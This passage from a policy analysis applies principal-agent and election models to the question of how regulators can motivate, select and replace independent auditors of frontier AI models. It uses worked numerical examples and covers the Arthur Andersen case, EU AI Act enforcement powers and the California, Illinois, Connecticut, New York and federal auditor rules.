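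By the same logic, making an auditor's designation more lucrative would increase V and so encourage effort, but it would also help opportunists pass as conscientious. Duggan and Martinelli add that imitation can itself do harm when voters want a moderate amount of something. For example, a politician may overstimulate the economy to look like a good economic manager. Similarly, an auditor might pad its reports with trivial faults or demand pointless tests to appear rigorous, while the developer and its customers bear the cost.

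This reply answers Fearon well if the regulator most needs to learn about an auditor's integrity or lasting habits of diligence, but less well if it most needs to learn about skill, since a skilled auditor may also be careless. In the water-utility case, the regulator could check the auditor's earlier jobs to see whether its staff routinely skip tests when a deadline approaches. If they do, their carelessness is a lasting trait, and dismissing the auditor serves both to select and to punish. If they skipped tests only once, the two aims still conflict.

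### When effort hides skill

In Fearon's argument, a threat fails because the principal doesn't want to carry it out. Ashworth and colleagues identify a different problem. Even when incentives succeed in making agents work hard, that effort can make good and poor types more difficult to tell apart.

Their model has two terms of office with an election in between. In each term, voters receive

g = f(a, θ) + ε,

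where a and θ are again effort and type (here high or low), and ε is luck. Even the politicians do not know their own type, so both types choose the same effort, and nobody can signal ability by working harder. In the second term there is no further election to win, so whoever holds office makes the least possible effort. Voters therefore re-elect the incumbent only if they consider the incumbent more likely than the challenger to be a high type.

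Since luck has the same spread at every level of effort, how much voters learn depends on the gap between what the high type and the low type would be expected to produce. Effort and type are substitutes if this gap shrinks when effort rises from a lower level a* to a higher level a**:

f(a**, high) − f(a**, low) ≤ f(a*, high) − f(a*, low).

They are complements if the gap grows. Ashworth and colleagues prove that more effort makes results less informative about type in the case of substitutes and more informative in the case of complements. With complements, stronger incentives improve both current performance and the choice of the next officeholder. With substitutes, they improve current performance but make selection worse. (In the table of scores above, effort adds one point for either type, so the gap stays at six and effort has no effect on learning.)

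Which case applies can depend on the task and on how much effort the agent is already making. Ashworth and colleagues imagine two legislators, one an expert on a bill's subject and the other a novice. If both are making little effort, the expert gains more from an extra hour of work, because the expert can improve the details while the novice is still learning the basics. If both are already working hard, the novice gains more, because the expert has only small improvements left to make.

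For auditors, effort and skill might be substitutes when the work is a long list of routine checks, because an unskilled auditor who patiently works through every item will find most of what a skilled one finds. They are more likely to be complements in an open-ended search for new ways around a model's safeguards, where extra hours are of little use to an auditor who doesn't know where to look.

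The next table gives hypothetical rates at which auditors detect a serious flaw. In this example, half of all auditors are skilled. Once the flaw is known, the regulator keeps an auditor that found it and replaces one that missed it with another from the same pool. The last column gives the probability that the auditor on the next job is skilled.

| Task and effort | Skilled auditor finds it | Unskilled auditor finds it | Belief in "skilled" after a find | Belief in "skilled" after a miss | Next auditor is skilled |
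|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, slack | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Substitutes, diligent | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% | 52.5% |
| Complements, slack | 30% | 25% | 55% | 48% | 51% |
| Complements, diligent | 90% | 40% | 69% | 14% | 62.5% |

When diligence substitutes for skill, it raises the average detection rate from 50 to 85 per cent but leaves the regulator only slightly better than chance at choosing a skilled auditor. When diligence complements skill, it raises the average detection rate from 27.5 to 65 per cent and also makes the regulator's choice more accurate.

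With substitutes, diligence on the first job may still be worth the loss of information. Suppose that the auditor on later jobs is slack. It will detect 54 per cent of flaws if the regulator chose it after slack work on the first job, and 51 per cent if the regulator chose it after diligent work. Diligence on the first job raises detection by 35 percentage points on that job and lowers it by three on every later job. The total loss exceeds the gain only if the chosen auditor does at least twelve later jobs without any new incentive or review.

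This example illustrates the model of Ashworth and colleagues but differs from it. In their model, results vary continuously and luck has the same spread whatever the agent does, whereas an auditor here either finds the flaw or misses it. With only two outcomes, a smaller gap between the detection rates of skilled and unskilled auditors does not always mean less information. If diligence raised those rates to 99 and 90 per cent, the gap would be only nine points, but a miss would lower the belief that an auditor is skilled from 50 to 9 per cent. A regulator would then learn less from a find and more from a miss.

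### When stronger incentives leave the principal worse off

Ashworth and colleagues also give a numerical example in which stronger incentives leave voters worse off overall. Sixty per cent of politicians are high types. At moderate effort, high types produce 37 and low types 35. At high effort, high types produce 39 and low types 38, so the gap narrows from 2 units to 1. At the minimum effort that everyone makes in the second term, high types still produce 36 but low types produce nothing.

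| | Moderate effort in first term | High effort in first term |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, first term | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| Chance of a high type in second term | 76% | 69% |
| Expected output, second term | 27.5 | 24.9 |
| Total | 63.7 | 63.5 |

Voters gain 2.4 from high effort in the first term and lose about 2.6 in the second. The loss is so large because a low type is useless without an incentive. If low types still produced 20 at minimum effort, the loss would be only 1.2, and voters would prefer high effort.

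Ashworth and colleagues show that when the incumbent and challenger come from the same pool, and nearly everyone in it is of one type, stronger incentives benefit voters overall, because voters gain little from telling candidates apart. A regulator has most reason to worry about losing information when good and poor auditors are both common, as may well be the case in a young profession without established credentials.

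Strong incentives can go together with a lenient standard. Suppose a regulator is 80 per cent confident that an established auditor is skilled, but would be only 50 per cent confident in a newcomer. It will replace the established auditor only after a score bad enough to outweigh this advantage. If luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the formula in Ashworth and colleagues' article puts the threshold for replacement at the midpoint between the expected scores of skilled and unskilled auditors, minus 1.39 divided by the gap between those scores. If slack auditors are expected to score 12 when skilled and 10 when unskilled, the threshold is 10.3. If diligence raises these scores to 12.6 and 12.3, the threshold falls to 7.8, although everyone is performing better. Skilled and unskilled auditors now perform so similarly that even a poor score is probably bad luck. Outsiders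 who see the regulator forgive such a score might wrongly conclude that it does nothing to motivate auditors.

Two regulators with identical rules may also get different amounts of effort from auditors. The threshold for retention depends on how hard the regulator expects auditors to work, and how hard they work depends on the threshold, so more than one set of expectations can be self-fulfilling.

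### Evidence from elections

Term limits let researchers compare politicians who can run again with those who cannot, known as lame ducks. The comparison is harder to interpret than it looks. In the scheme that Aruoba and colleagues use for governors with a two-term limit,

first-term performance = baseline + discipline,

second-term performance = baseline + selection − mimicking.

Discipline is the extra effort that bad governors make because they want to be re-elected. Selection is the improvement that comes from voters re-electing more of the good ones. Mimicking is the loss when bad governors win a second term by imitating good ones and then stop trying. First-term performance minus second-term performance equals discipline minus selection plus mimicking, so the difference can be small even when the effects are large.

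Aruoba and colleagues made this comparison using job approval ratings of governors in 32 US states and found no significant difference between first and second terms. Among governors who won re-election, approval was 5 to 6 percentage points higher in the first term than in the second in monthly and yearly data. Selection cannot explain this drop, because the same people served both terms. But when they averaged each governor's ratings over a whole term, the difference was only 2 points and no longer significant.

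To separate the effects, they then estimated a model in which good governors always work hard and bad ones do so only if it helps them win re-election. They estimate that 52 per cent of governors are good. The chance of a second term leads 27 per cent of bad governors to work hard in their first, which raises the share of all governors who work hard by 13 percentage points. Compared with a one-term limit, allowing a second term raises voters' lifetime welfare by 4.2 per cent. About two-thirds of this gain comes from discipline and the rest from selection. Bad governors' mimicking of good ones reduces the selection effect by about 30 per cent.

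These estimates suggest that elections serve both purposes, though discipline contributes more. However, the model defines a bad governor as one who shirks without an incentive, so any governor who deserves punishment is also a poor choice for the future. It therefore can't show how voters treat a talented but lazy governor, the case where the conflict Fearon describes is strongest. Approval ratings are also an imperfect measure of performance because they may reflect events outside a governor's control.

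Aruoba and colleagues review studies that used other comparisons. Alt and colleagues measured discipline by comparing first-term governors who could run again with first-term governors who could not. Voters had screened both groups once, so the groups differed mainly in their incentives. To measure selection, they compared lame ducks in their first term with lame ducks in a later one, who had the same incentives but had survived more elections. They could not reject the hypothesis that discipline and selection are equally strong. Ferraz and Finan compared corruption among second-term Brazilian mayors with corruption among first-term mayors who later won re-election, and attributed most of the difference to discipline.

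Sieg and Yoon found that selection can be valuable when voters learn quickly. In their model of US governors, a first term fully reveals how competent a governor is, and re-election lets voters keep the competent ones. A two-term limit generally makes voters worse off than unlimited re-election, by up to 6 per cent. Aruoba and colleagues instead compared one term with two, so the two percentages do not conflict.

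Term length and pay also affect performance. Dal Bó and Rossi studied two episodes in which the Argentine Congress assigned term lengths at random. Legislators with longer terms worked harder, probably because they had more time to benefit from their effort. Gagliarducci and Nannicini studied Italian mayors, whose pay jumps at certain thresholds, and found that higher pay improved performance, mostly by attracting more competent candidates. This suggests that the rewards of a job may improve selection before a designation body makes any retention decision.

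### From voters to regulators

The basic incentive condition applies to any agent that values its position, including an auditor. The incentive to work hard also depends on whether effort visibly affects the principal's decision. Aruoba and colleagues estimate that if voters could observe effort perfectly, 42 per cent of bad governors would work hard, but voters' welfare would rise by only 0.5 per cent. Elections would still depend partly on chance, and selection would weaken because more bad governors would imitate good ones. If chance were also removed, every bad governor would work hard and welfare would rise by 4.8 per cent. A regulator that decides on documented performance may come closer to these conditions than an electorate does, but it has no equivalent of a monthly approval poll and must often judge an auditor on a handful of signals.

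The assumption of a final term fits auditors less well than governors. Term limits eventually leave governors with no re-election to work for, but an auditor can keep renewing its designation. Its effort need not collapse after the first renewal, so choosing a skilled auditor at that point matters less than in the example where low types end up producing nothing. An auditor that plans to leave the market, or knows it must soon give up a client, is closer to a governor in a final term.

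Ashworth and colleagues assume that agents do not know their own ability. That is also doubtful for an established auditor, which can compare its staff with its rivals' staff. An auditor that knows it is weak may work harder than a strong one to hide its weakness, or avoid jobs that would expose it. Duggan and Martinelli's model, in which agents know their type, may then be the better guide.

Unlike voters, a regulator can usually impose fines, which let it punish a skilled auditor without losing it. A regulator that oversees twenty auditors may also carry out a threat against one, even when it would rather keep that auditor, so that the other nineteen stay careful. A legislature could commit the regulator in advance by requiring automatic suspension for any auditor that omits a mandatory test. California's SB 813 instead lists conduct for the state to consider when it decides on a suspension,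 so officials can still use the forward-looking reasoning that Fearon described. Even under an automatic rule, auditors may expect officials to find a reason for an exception if only three firms can test a frontier model.

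## Repeated replacement and the shortage of replacements

A regulator that cannot make auditors work hard may still end up with a good one if it keeps replacing those that disappoint it. Ashworth and colleagues' model covers only two terms, too few for this to happen. Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, study where the process leads when it runs indefinitely.

In their model, a principal draws agents one at a time from an endless pool. Good agents always work, while opportunists, as before, shirk when it suits them. In each period, the principal looks at the incumbent's past results and either keeps it or takes a small loss to replace it with a random newcomer. The agent then decides in secret whether to work, and the result depends partly on luck. A dismissed agent never returns. The principal cares only about the current period, so it picks whichever agent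 is more likely to work now. The model is about voters and politicians, but Kartik and colleagues also apply it to politicians who oversee civil servants.

In an equilibrium, each party does the best it can given correct expectations of what the others will do. One game can have several equilibria. The main theorem is that no equilibrium has effort in every period if and only if every equilibrium eventually reaches permanent effort. If the threat of dismissal is strong enough to keep opportunists working in every period, then in one equilibrium they do, but in another, shirking keeps recurring. If the threat is too weak for that, opportunists shirk some of the time early on, but in every equilibrium the principal eventually has an agent that works in every later period.

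The threat is stronger when effort is cheap, agents are patient and results reflect effort accurately. Suppose that a result is either good or bad and matches the agent's effort with probability p. Let κ be the cost of effort as a share of what the job is worth in each period, and δ the weight an agent gives to the next period relative to this one. The threat of dismissal can keep opportunists working in every period if and only if

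δ ≥ κ / (p − (1 − p)(1 − κ)).

Suppose thorough work uses up 30 per cent of the value of an auditor's job. If results match effort 90 per cent of the time, δ needs to be only 0.36, so even a short-sighted auditor might work thoroughly. At 60 per cent accuracy, δ must be at least 0.94. At 55 per cent, it would have to exceed 1, so no auditor is patient enough. AI auditing is probably near the low end of this accuracy range, because regulators seldom learn whether a clean report was correct.

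### Why weak discipline leads to selection

When opportunists shirk, the principal can learn from how their results differ from those of good agents. Suppose that half of all auditors are good, that results match effort 60 per cent of the time, and that opportunists dislike effort so much that they never work. Each good result multiplies the odds that an auditor is good by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each bad result divides them by 1.5. The regulator therefore keeps an auditor until its bad results outnumber its good ones, because until then it is at least as likely as a newcomer to be good.

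Every opportunist eventually loses its place because its bad results come to outnumber its good ones, on average after five audits. Two-thirds of good auditors also lose their place, usually because of bad luck early on. The remaining third accumulate enough good results that their bad ones never outnumber them. One newcomer in six is therefore a good auditor that stays permanently, and the regulator will on average go through five others, over 25 audits, before it finds one.

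Kartik and colleagues prove that the same result holds in general when discipline is weak. The principal eventually replaces every opportunist, and each good agent has some chance of staying forever, so with an endless supply of newcomers the principal eventually finds a good agent who stays. This holds even if good agents are so rare that newcomers almost always shirk. The principal is then reluctant to replace anybody, but an opportunist's record eventually becomes so poor that even a random newcomer looks better.

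### Dismissal despite a favourable reputation

Strong discipline doesn't guarantee this outcome, because a principal may dismiss agents that are better than average. Suppose again that half of all auditors are good, but that results now match effort 90 per cent of the time and opportunists work on half of their first audits. A good first result raises the probability that an auditor is good from 50 to 64 per cent. Everyone expects that auditor to work on its second audit, whether it is good or opportunistic, so they attribute a bad second result to bad luck and its reputation stays at 64 per cent.

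Suppose, however, that everyone also expects an opportunist to stop working after such a result. The auditor will then work on its next audit only if it is good, which has a probability of 64 per cent. A newcomer will work with a probability of 75 per cent, because half of newcomers are good and half of the rest work on their first audit. The regulator therefore replaces the auditor, even though it is more likely than the newcomer to be good. Good auditors have bad luck too, so the regulator eventually replaces them all, and each new opportunist may shirk.

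Kartik and colleagues show that any equilibrium that never reaches permanent effort must include such dismissals. An equilibrium in which everybody works is also possible under the same conditions, so the outcome depends on what auditors and regulators expect of each other. High turnover among auditors is therefore poor evidence that a regulator is removing the bad ones.

### What the guarantee requires

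The guarantee of eventual selection depends on assumptions that are doubtful for AI. The pool must contain some good agents, because if everyone is an opportunist, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone shirks forever. New agents must also be independent draws, so that one auditor's failure is not evidence about the next auditor's quality. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that the social networks and ideas about risk of AI evaluators and developers' staff overlap so much that the field could become a "monoculture". A replacement auditor might then have the same blind spots as its predecessor.

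Replacement must also be cheap. Suppose a thorough audit is worth $10 million more to the public than a careless one, 30 per cent of available auditors are good, and the rest shirk. If the regulator replaces an auditor it knows is careless, the expected value of the next audit rises by $3 million. If replacement costs $5 million in delays and preparation, a regulator that looks only one audit ahead will keep the careless auditor. Kartik and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Myerson, in which replacement is so costly that opportunists always shirk and never lose their jobs.

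A regulator that plans ten audits ahead would expect to gain $30 million from the same change, so it would accept the cost. But Kartik and colleagues could not establish whether their guarantee holds for a patient principal, because they could not rule out that such a principal eventually dismisses every good agent as well.

The theorem also assumes that types never change and that agents leave only when the principal dismisses them. If agents sometimes leave for other reasons and discipline is weak, permanent effort becomes impossible. But good agents still hold the job nearly all the time if such departures are rare enough. In the example above, the search took 25 audits on average. If the auditor that finally stays loses its best staff to a developer after another 25 audits, the regulator will have spent about as long looking for a good auditor as benefiting from one.

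The most serious difficulty is that the principal has to survive the bad agents it tries along the way. The table extends the earlier example, in which results match effort 60 per cent of the time. It assumes that each careless audit has a 1 per cent chance of letting a disaster through and that careful audits never do.

| Share of newcomers that are good | Auditors tried, including the one that stays | Audits before that one starts | Chance of a disaster on the way |
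|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 25 | 12% |
| 30% | 10 | 45 | 24% |
| 10% | 30 | 145 | 54% |

If a disaster does irreversible damage, finding a good auditor afterwards does little to make up for it. Learning by replacement works for minor failures that everyone can recover from, such as a missed flaw that another tester finds before release. A regulator worried about catastrophes needs to tell good auditors from bad ones before it relies on them.

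### How many auditors and developers there are

Even in the table's most favourable row, filling one job takes six auditors, about as many as the whole field had at the start of 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It estimates that specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. METR had about 21 to 50 employees, Apollo had 15 to 20, and the UK institute had more than 100 technical staff.

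Eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets shared standards for such work, in December 2025. Adding the four private evaluators above, two of which are also founders, gives a broader count of ten. Far fewer could take over any particular audit, because Apollo mainly tests for deception and SecureBio for biological risks. Brundage and colleagues say that frontier AI auditing did not yet exist under a strict definition, which requires deep access to confidential information and covers the whole company.

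Developers do most of their own testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. Developers had carried out 68 per cent of these. Outsiders had carried out the other 165 or so, and the same outside organisations appeared repeatedly. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, also says that few third-party organisations exist to assess frontier models.

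These few evaluators are short of time as well as staff. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some say they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Many also share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that because access is voluntary, evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies. A developer can easily threaten to drop an evaluator, since in most places it may release a model without one. Making the same threat is much harder for a regulator that needs every available auditor.

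Suppose six auditors each examine four models a year, and each model has one serious flaw. Five of the auditors find 90 per cent of flaws, and a careless sixth finds 50 per cent, so together they find 20 of the 24. If the regulator removes the careless auditor, the other five must take on its four models. If the extra work reduces their detection rate below 83 per cent, they will find fewer than 20 flaws, and the public will be less safe.

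More auditors are on the way. Kalkar and colleagues report that a Connecticut pilot lets the state select up to five IVOs, and that Anthropic has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation practice. However, selecting IVOs does not by itself train any testers, and a regulator may not want a replacement that a developer helped create.

The number of frontier developers is also small. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. When they compare company safety policies, they name seven developers, all American: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Elsewhere they mention Mistral, a French company, and a growing number of Chinese systems. A hospital unhappy with its supplier can switch to another, but a government that wants to deter all these developers could do without only a few of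 them.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Mergers had reduced the number of large financial auditing firms from eight in the 1980s to five by 2002, when Arthur Andersen dissolved after the scandal at its client Enron, an energy company. *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that the remaining "Big 4" audited over 78 per cent of US public companies, and that these clients accounted for 99 per cent of all public companies' sales.

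Many companies had fewer than four auditors to choose from. In some industries, one firm had most of the relevant experience. PricewaterhouseCoopers, for example, audited 76 per cent of petroleum and coal companies, according to Accounting Today. Under rules that Congress tightened in 2002, a firm also cannot audit a company to which it sells certain other services. A further report, GAO (2003), found that some large companies worried that these rules would leave them few alternatives if they had to change auditors. Treasury & Risk (2008) describes a later GAO survey, in which 82 per cent of large companies said they had at most three firms to choose from, and about 60 per cent thought there was too little competition.

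Smaller firms did not fill the gap because, according to the GAO's list quoted in Accounting Today's *An Uncertain, and Scary Future*, they lacked staff, technical expertise, capital, global reach and reputation. ProMarket recounts that in 2008 the GAO still thought concentration was unlikely to fall soon, and found no general agreement on any proposal to reduce it.

Andersen's collapse also did not necessarily replace bad auditors with better ones. A study described in Accountancy Age's *The impact of another Andersen* found that KPMG and Ernst & Young gained most of Andersen's clients by buying its former offices. If the staff came with the offices, many companies kept much the same auditors under a new firm name. This may have preserved useful knowledge of the clients, but it would have done little to select better auditors.

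The GAO concluded in 2008 that concentration posed no immediate threat to competition on fees. The greater harm was that removing another firm became much harder. With three firms left, a company that could not use one because of a conflict of interest would have had only two to choose from. Andersen's end showed the surviving firms that a giant firm could disappear, which may have made them more careful. But they could also reason that no government would want to lose another. The threat of removal works mainly when firms believe it, and it becomes weaker each time a regulator carries it out.

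### What removing a developer could mean

A government can remove a developer from a market without closing the company. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. National authorities enforce most of the Act, but the Commission alone has jurisdiction over these models, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains. The provision on the European Commission's *Article 93* page allows it to request that a developer:

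- comply with its legal obligations;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

A developer can be fined for ignoring what the Act calls a "request". Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers during these talks to reduce a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission make the offer binding and close the matter.

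These powers apply to a model, so the Commission can remove one product and leave its maker in business. Customers could then fall back on an older model from the same company, which usually costs less than switching suppliers. A regulator might also restrict only the dangerous use. After the attack on the water utility, for instance, it could bar the model from security work until the developer repairs the safeguards, while hospitals continue to use it for translation. Partial removal harms customers less, so developers have more reason to believe a regulator would carry it out.

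A partial measure also fits the evidence better. Kalkar and colleagues argue that an evaluator's finding should apply only to the version and use it examined, not to a developer or model family in general. But if the flaw arose because managers ignored warnings, the company's next model may well have a similar flaw. The regulator would then do better to hold back new releases until the company has changed how it responds to warnings.

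Withdrawal has practical limits too. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot retrieve copies of an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. A company that loses access to the European market can still sell elsewhere, so how much this threat deters it depends on how much of its income comes from Europe.

### Making the threat of replacement credible

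Probation is the quickest of these measures to introduce because it doesn't require a successor at the start. The regulator keeps the auditor for a set period, perhaps a year, and announces what would lead to dismissal at the end. Kalkar and colleagues propose a version for IVOs in which serious or repeated deficiencies would pause new assignments and trigger a review of the designation. Probation gives the regulator time to prepare another firm, which makes dismissal easier when the period ends. If the regulator doesn't use that time, it will face the same choice again, and the auditor will know this. Probation is unsuitable where one more careless audit could be disastrous, unless someone else checks the auditor's work in the meantime.

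Fixed terms go further, because an auditor has to leave on schedule whatever its record. The regulator must always have a successor in preparation, which makes early dismissal easier as well. But an auditor has less reason to protect a job it will soon lose anyway. In the earlier example with 60 per cent accuracy, the threat of dismissal needed a δ of at least 0.94, and an auditor with a δ of 0.95 would work. If each audit also had a one-in-five chance of being its last, the effective value would be 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, and the threat would fail. On the last audit before a known end date, the auditor is in the same position as a lame-duck governor. Fixed terms also force out the good auditors that took so long to find, a high price in a field with so few. (Legislatures give regulators themselves fixed terms for other reasons, mainly to protect their independence.)

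A standby auditor seems a better choice for the next few years. The regulator pays a second firm to obtain clearance, learn the developer's systems and perhaps do a small share of the testing. Suppose this cuts the cost of changing auditors in the earlier example from $5 million to $1 million. Dismissing a careless auditor raises the expected value of the next audit by $3 million, so it is now worthwhile even for a regulator that looks only one audit ahead. The standby's retainer doesn't affect this decision because the regulator has already paid it.

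The standby could stay in practice by doing work that is useful in itself. Kalkar and colleagues suggest an independent panel, with its own reserve fund, to give second opinions on disputed findings. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could check an audit by having another auditor repeat it with the same access. The theory is tentatively encouraging. Kartik and colleagues describe unfinished work by Ali in which a principal can alternate between just two agents. Under some conditions, both eventually work all the time, without any selection of good types. But a standby uses up scarce staff, and it can take over only if the developer gives it access. If it has hired from the same few laboratories as the main auditor, it may also miss the same flaws.

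Only support for new entrants enlarges the pool, but it will take years. Brundage and colleagues recommend extra training for academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills. They also want limited legal protection for auditors acting in good faith, who might otherwise avoid the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits. Newcomers could begin as subcontractors on a larger firm's audit and build a record before leading their own. They will also need access to models and tools. The head of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that his firm would need information about unpublished software vulnerabilities for a harder security test, and that information about just one can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

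Entrants also have to be competent and honest. If a subsidy raises the number of auditors from ten to twenty, but only one of the newcomers is both, a regulator choosing at random among them will probably get a worse audit next time. With the proportions in the table's last row, it would need to try 30 auditors on average before finding one worth keeping.

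## Licences, registers and credentials

A licence lets a regulator judge auditors before relying on them, instead of having to learn about them from their failures. The licensing agency looks at what applicants can show in advance, such as their staff, written methods and finances, and admits those that meet a standard. Weaker forms of entry control include registers, which list everyone who does a certain kind of work, and voluntary designations, which mark out some firms without barring the rest.

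### The two errors of entry screening

If an agency that screens auditors raises its standard, it will admit fewer poor ones but also refuse more good ones.

Suppose 20 firms apply to audit frontier models and six are good. The agency scores each application. Good firms score 65 on average and poor ones 50, with normally distributed random error that has a standard deviation of 10. Developers need 24 audits a year, and each firm can do four. Developers choose at random among the firms that pass.

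| Pass mark | Good firms refused | Poor firms admitted | Firms admitted | Share that are good | Models examined by a good firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 50% | 12.6 | 44% | 10.7 |
| 60 | 31% | 16% | 6.4 | 65% | 15.6 |
| 70 | 69% | 2% | 2.2 | 85% | 7.4 |

The highest pass mark admits the best group of firms, but only about two pass, so 15 models have to wait or go unaudited. The lowest pass mark admits twice as many firms as developers need, and more than half of them are poor.

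The best pass mark depends on what each error costs. Let π be the share of applicants that are good, B the benefit of admitting a good firm and H the harm of admitting a poor one. The agency should admit an applicant with score s if

P(s | good) / P(s | poor) ≥ ((1 − π) / π) × (H / B).

In the example, this gives a pass mark of 63 if H equals B, and 74 if H is five times as large. A poor audit could do that much harm if it persuades hospitals or utilities to trust a model they would otherwise have treated with caution. But B rises when auditors are scarce, because refusing a good firm may then leave a model with no independent examination. So the strictest standard isn't always best, even for a regulator that fears catastrophes.

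A more accurate assessment reduces both errors. If the standard deviation fell from 10 to 5, an agency with a pass mark of 60 would refuse 16 per cent of good firms instead of 31, and admit 2 per cent of poor ones instead of 16. The value of a licence therefore depends heavily on what the agency examines.

### California's register and its voluntary designation

California has a compulsory register for AI auditors and a higher, voluntary designation. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered" audit must register with the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an evaluator that only measures what a model can do may fall outside the definition.

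According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must file its name and contact details, the laws it audits under, any certificates it holds, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must refer to any standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any accuracy claims. The law doesn't require the agency to test any of this before issuing a registration number. Good and poor firms will probably register at about the same rate, so a number on its own is almost no evidence of quality. The state must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement, but auditors must also display their number on all advertising for covered audits, where customers may well mistake it for an endorsement.

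The register is more useful after an auditor has started work. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency must keep the reports until ten years after the auditor leaves the register. Auditors must keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years. They may not audit their own work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a major role in the matter under audit as an employee of the client.

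Individual auditors may not negotiate for a job with the client during an audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. Without that rule, an auditor can write the report hoping for an offer and accept one the day after finishing it.

The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, but must first give it written notice and a reasonable opportunity to "cure or contest" the removal. A chance to fix the problem makes more sense for late paperwork than for a missed flaw that has already caused harm. If the auditor is a licensed accountant in good standing, the state's accountancy board investigates instead.

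SB 813, which creates the designation of IVO, is more demanding. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, along with any documents the agency needs to check the application. The agency must consider whether they can assess AI risks, have staff with enough expertise, manage conflicts of interest and remain independent of the companies they assess. Besides the doubts about integrity and competence mentioned earlier, the text on GovBuddy lists these matters to consider before suspending or ending a designation:

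- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in applications, audit reports or disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

A firm that follows its documented method but misses a serious flaw breaks none of these rules, so the agency would have to argue that missing the flaw casts doubt on the firm's competence.

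The two California laws were meant to stop companies from evaluating their own work, CBS News reports in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Yet neither law obliges a developer to hire an auditor. A developer still has some reason to hire one, because a court may treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, if someone sues over harm from its model. A law-firm summary on Mondaq suggests that courts may count the audit in the developer's favour.

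An earlier version of SB 813 offered a stronger reward for certification. If an approved private body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the injured party showed otherwise. This would have increased demand for certificates, but also made a lenient certifier especially valuable to a careless developer. The same version limited each body's approval to a renewable three-year term, whereas the enacted law sets no term.

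### California's faster timetable and its experts' proposals

Nine days after signing both laws, Governor Gavin Newsom brought their deadlines forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months early, and to open the register by 1 December 2027, 13 months early. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029. The order also calls for recommendations on stronger laws, including whether to place IVOs inside developers' offices.

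Those recommendations, which the agency produced with four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford, would turn the voluntary designation into a licence. Companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked enough independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The experts also want the state to consider assigning auditors to developers.

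UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed auditors would have to give regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could then compare what an auditor reported with what later went wrong, which could make revocation better informed than under SB 813. None of the proposals is binding, and legislators cannot introduce bills until they return on 7 December.

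Compulsory testing would raise demand for auditors while licensing limited their number. A strict independence requirement might exclude some of the most capable auditors. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The state might refuse a good evaluator if it treated such help as a disqualifying conflict of interest, but ignoring the help might mean licensing firms that cannot work without the goodwill of the companies they examine.

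### Other states and Congress

The next table compares the California rules with those of other states and a federal bill. Kalkar and colleagues summarise the Connecticut law and the federal bill but do not list the criteria for approving auditors or the grounds for removing them.

| Law or proposal | Who decides | What they check | Compulsory? | When it applies | How status is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
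| California AB 1405 | Government Operations Agency | Information the auditor files | Yes, for covered audits | Register by December 2027, ban on others from 2029 | Removal for a violation, after notice |
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Methods, staff, conflicts, independence | No | Criteria due by May 2027 | Suspension or termination |
| California experts' proposal | The state | Independence and expertise | Yes | If legislators adopt it | Revocation |
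| Illinois SB 315 | The developer chooses its auditor | Safety expertise, financial independence | Yes, for large frontier developers | 2028 | Auditors have no official status to lose |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Department of Consumer Protection | Not listed | No | Pilot under a law passed in May 2026 | Not listed |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill) | Department of Commerce | Not listed | Yes, for very large frontier developers | If Congress passes it | Not listed |
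| New York RAISE Act | State office called DIGIT | Developers' safety frameworks, after registration | Yes, for large frontier developers | January 2027 | State can act against developers that fail to register |

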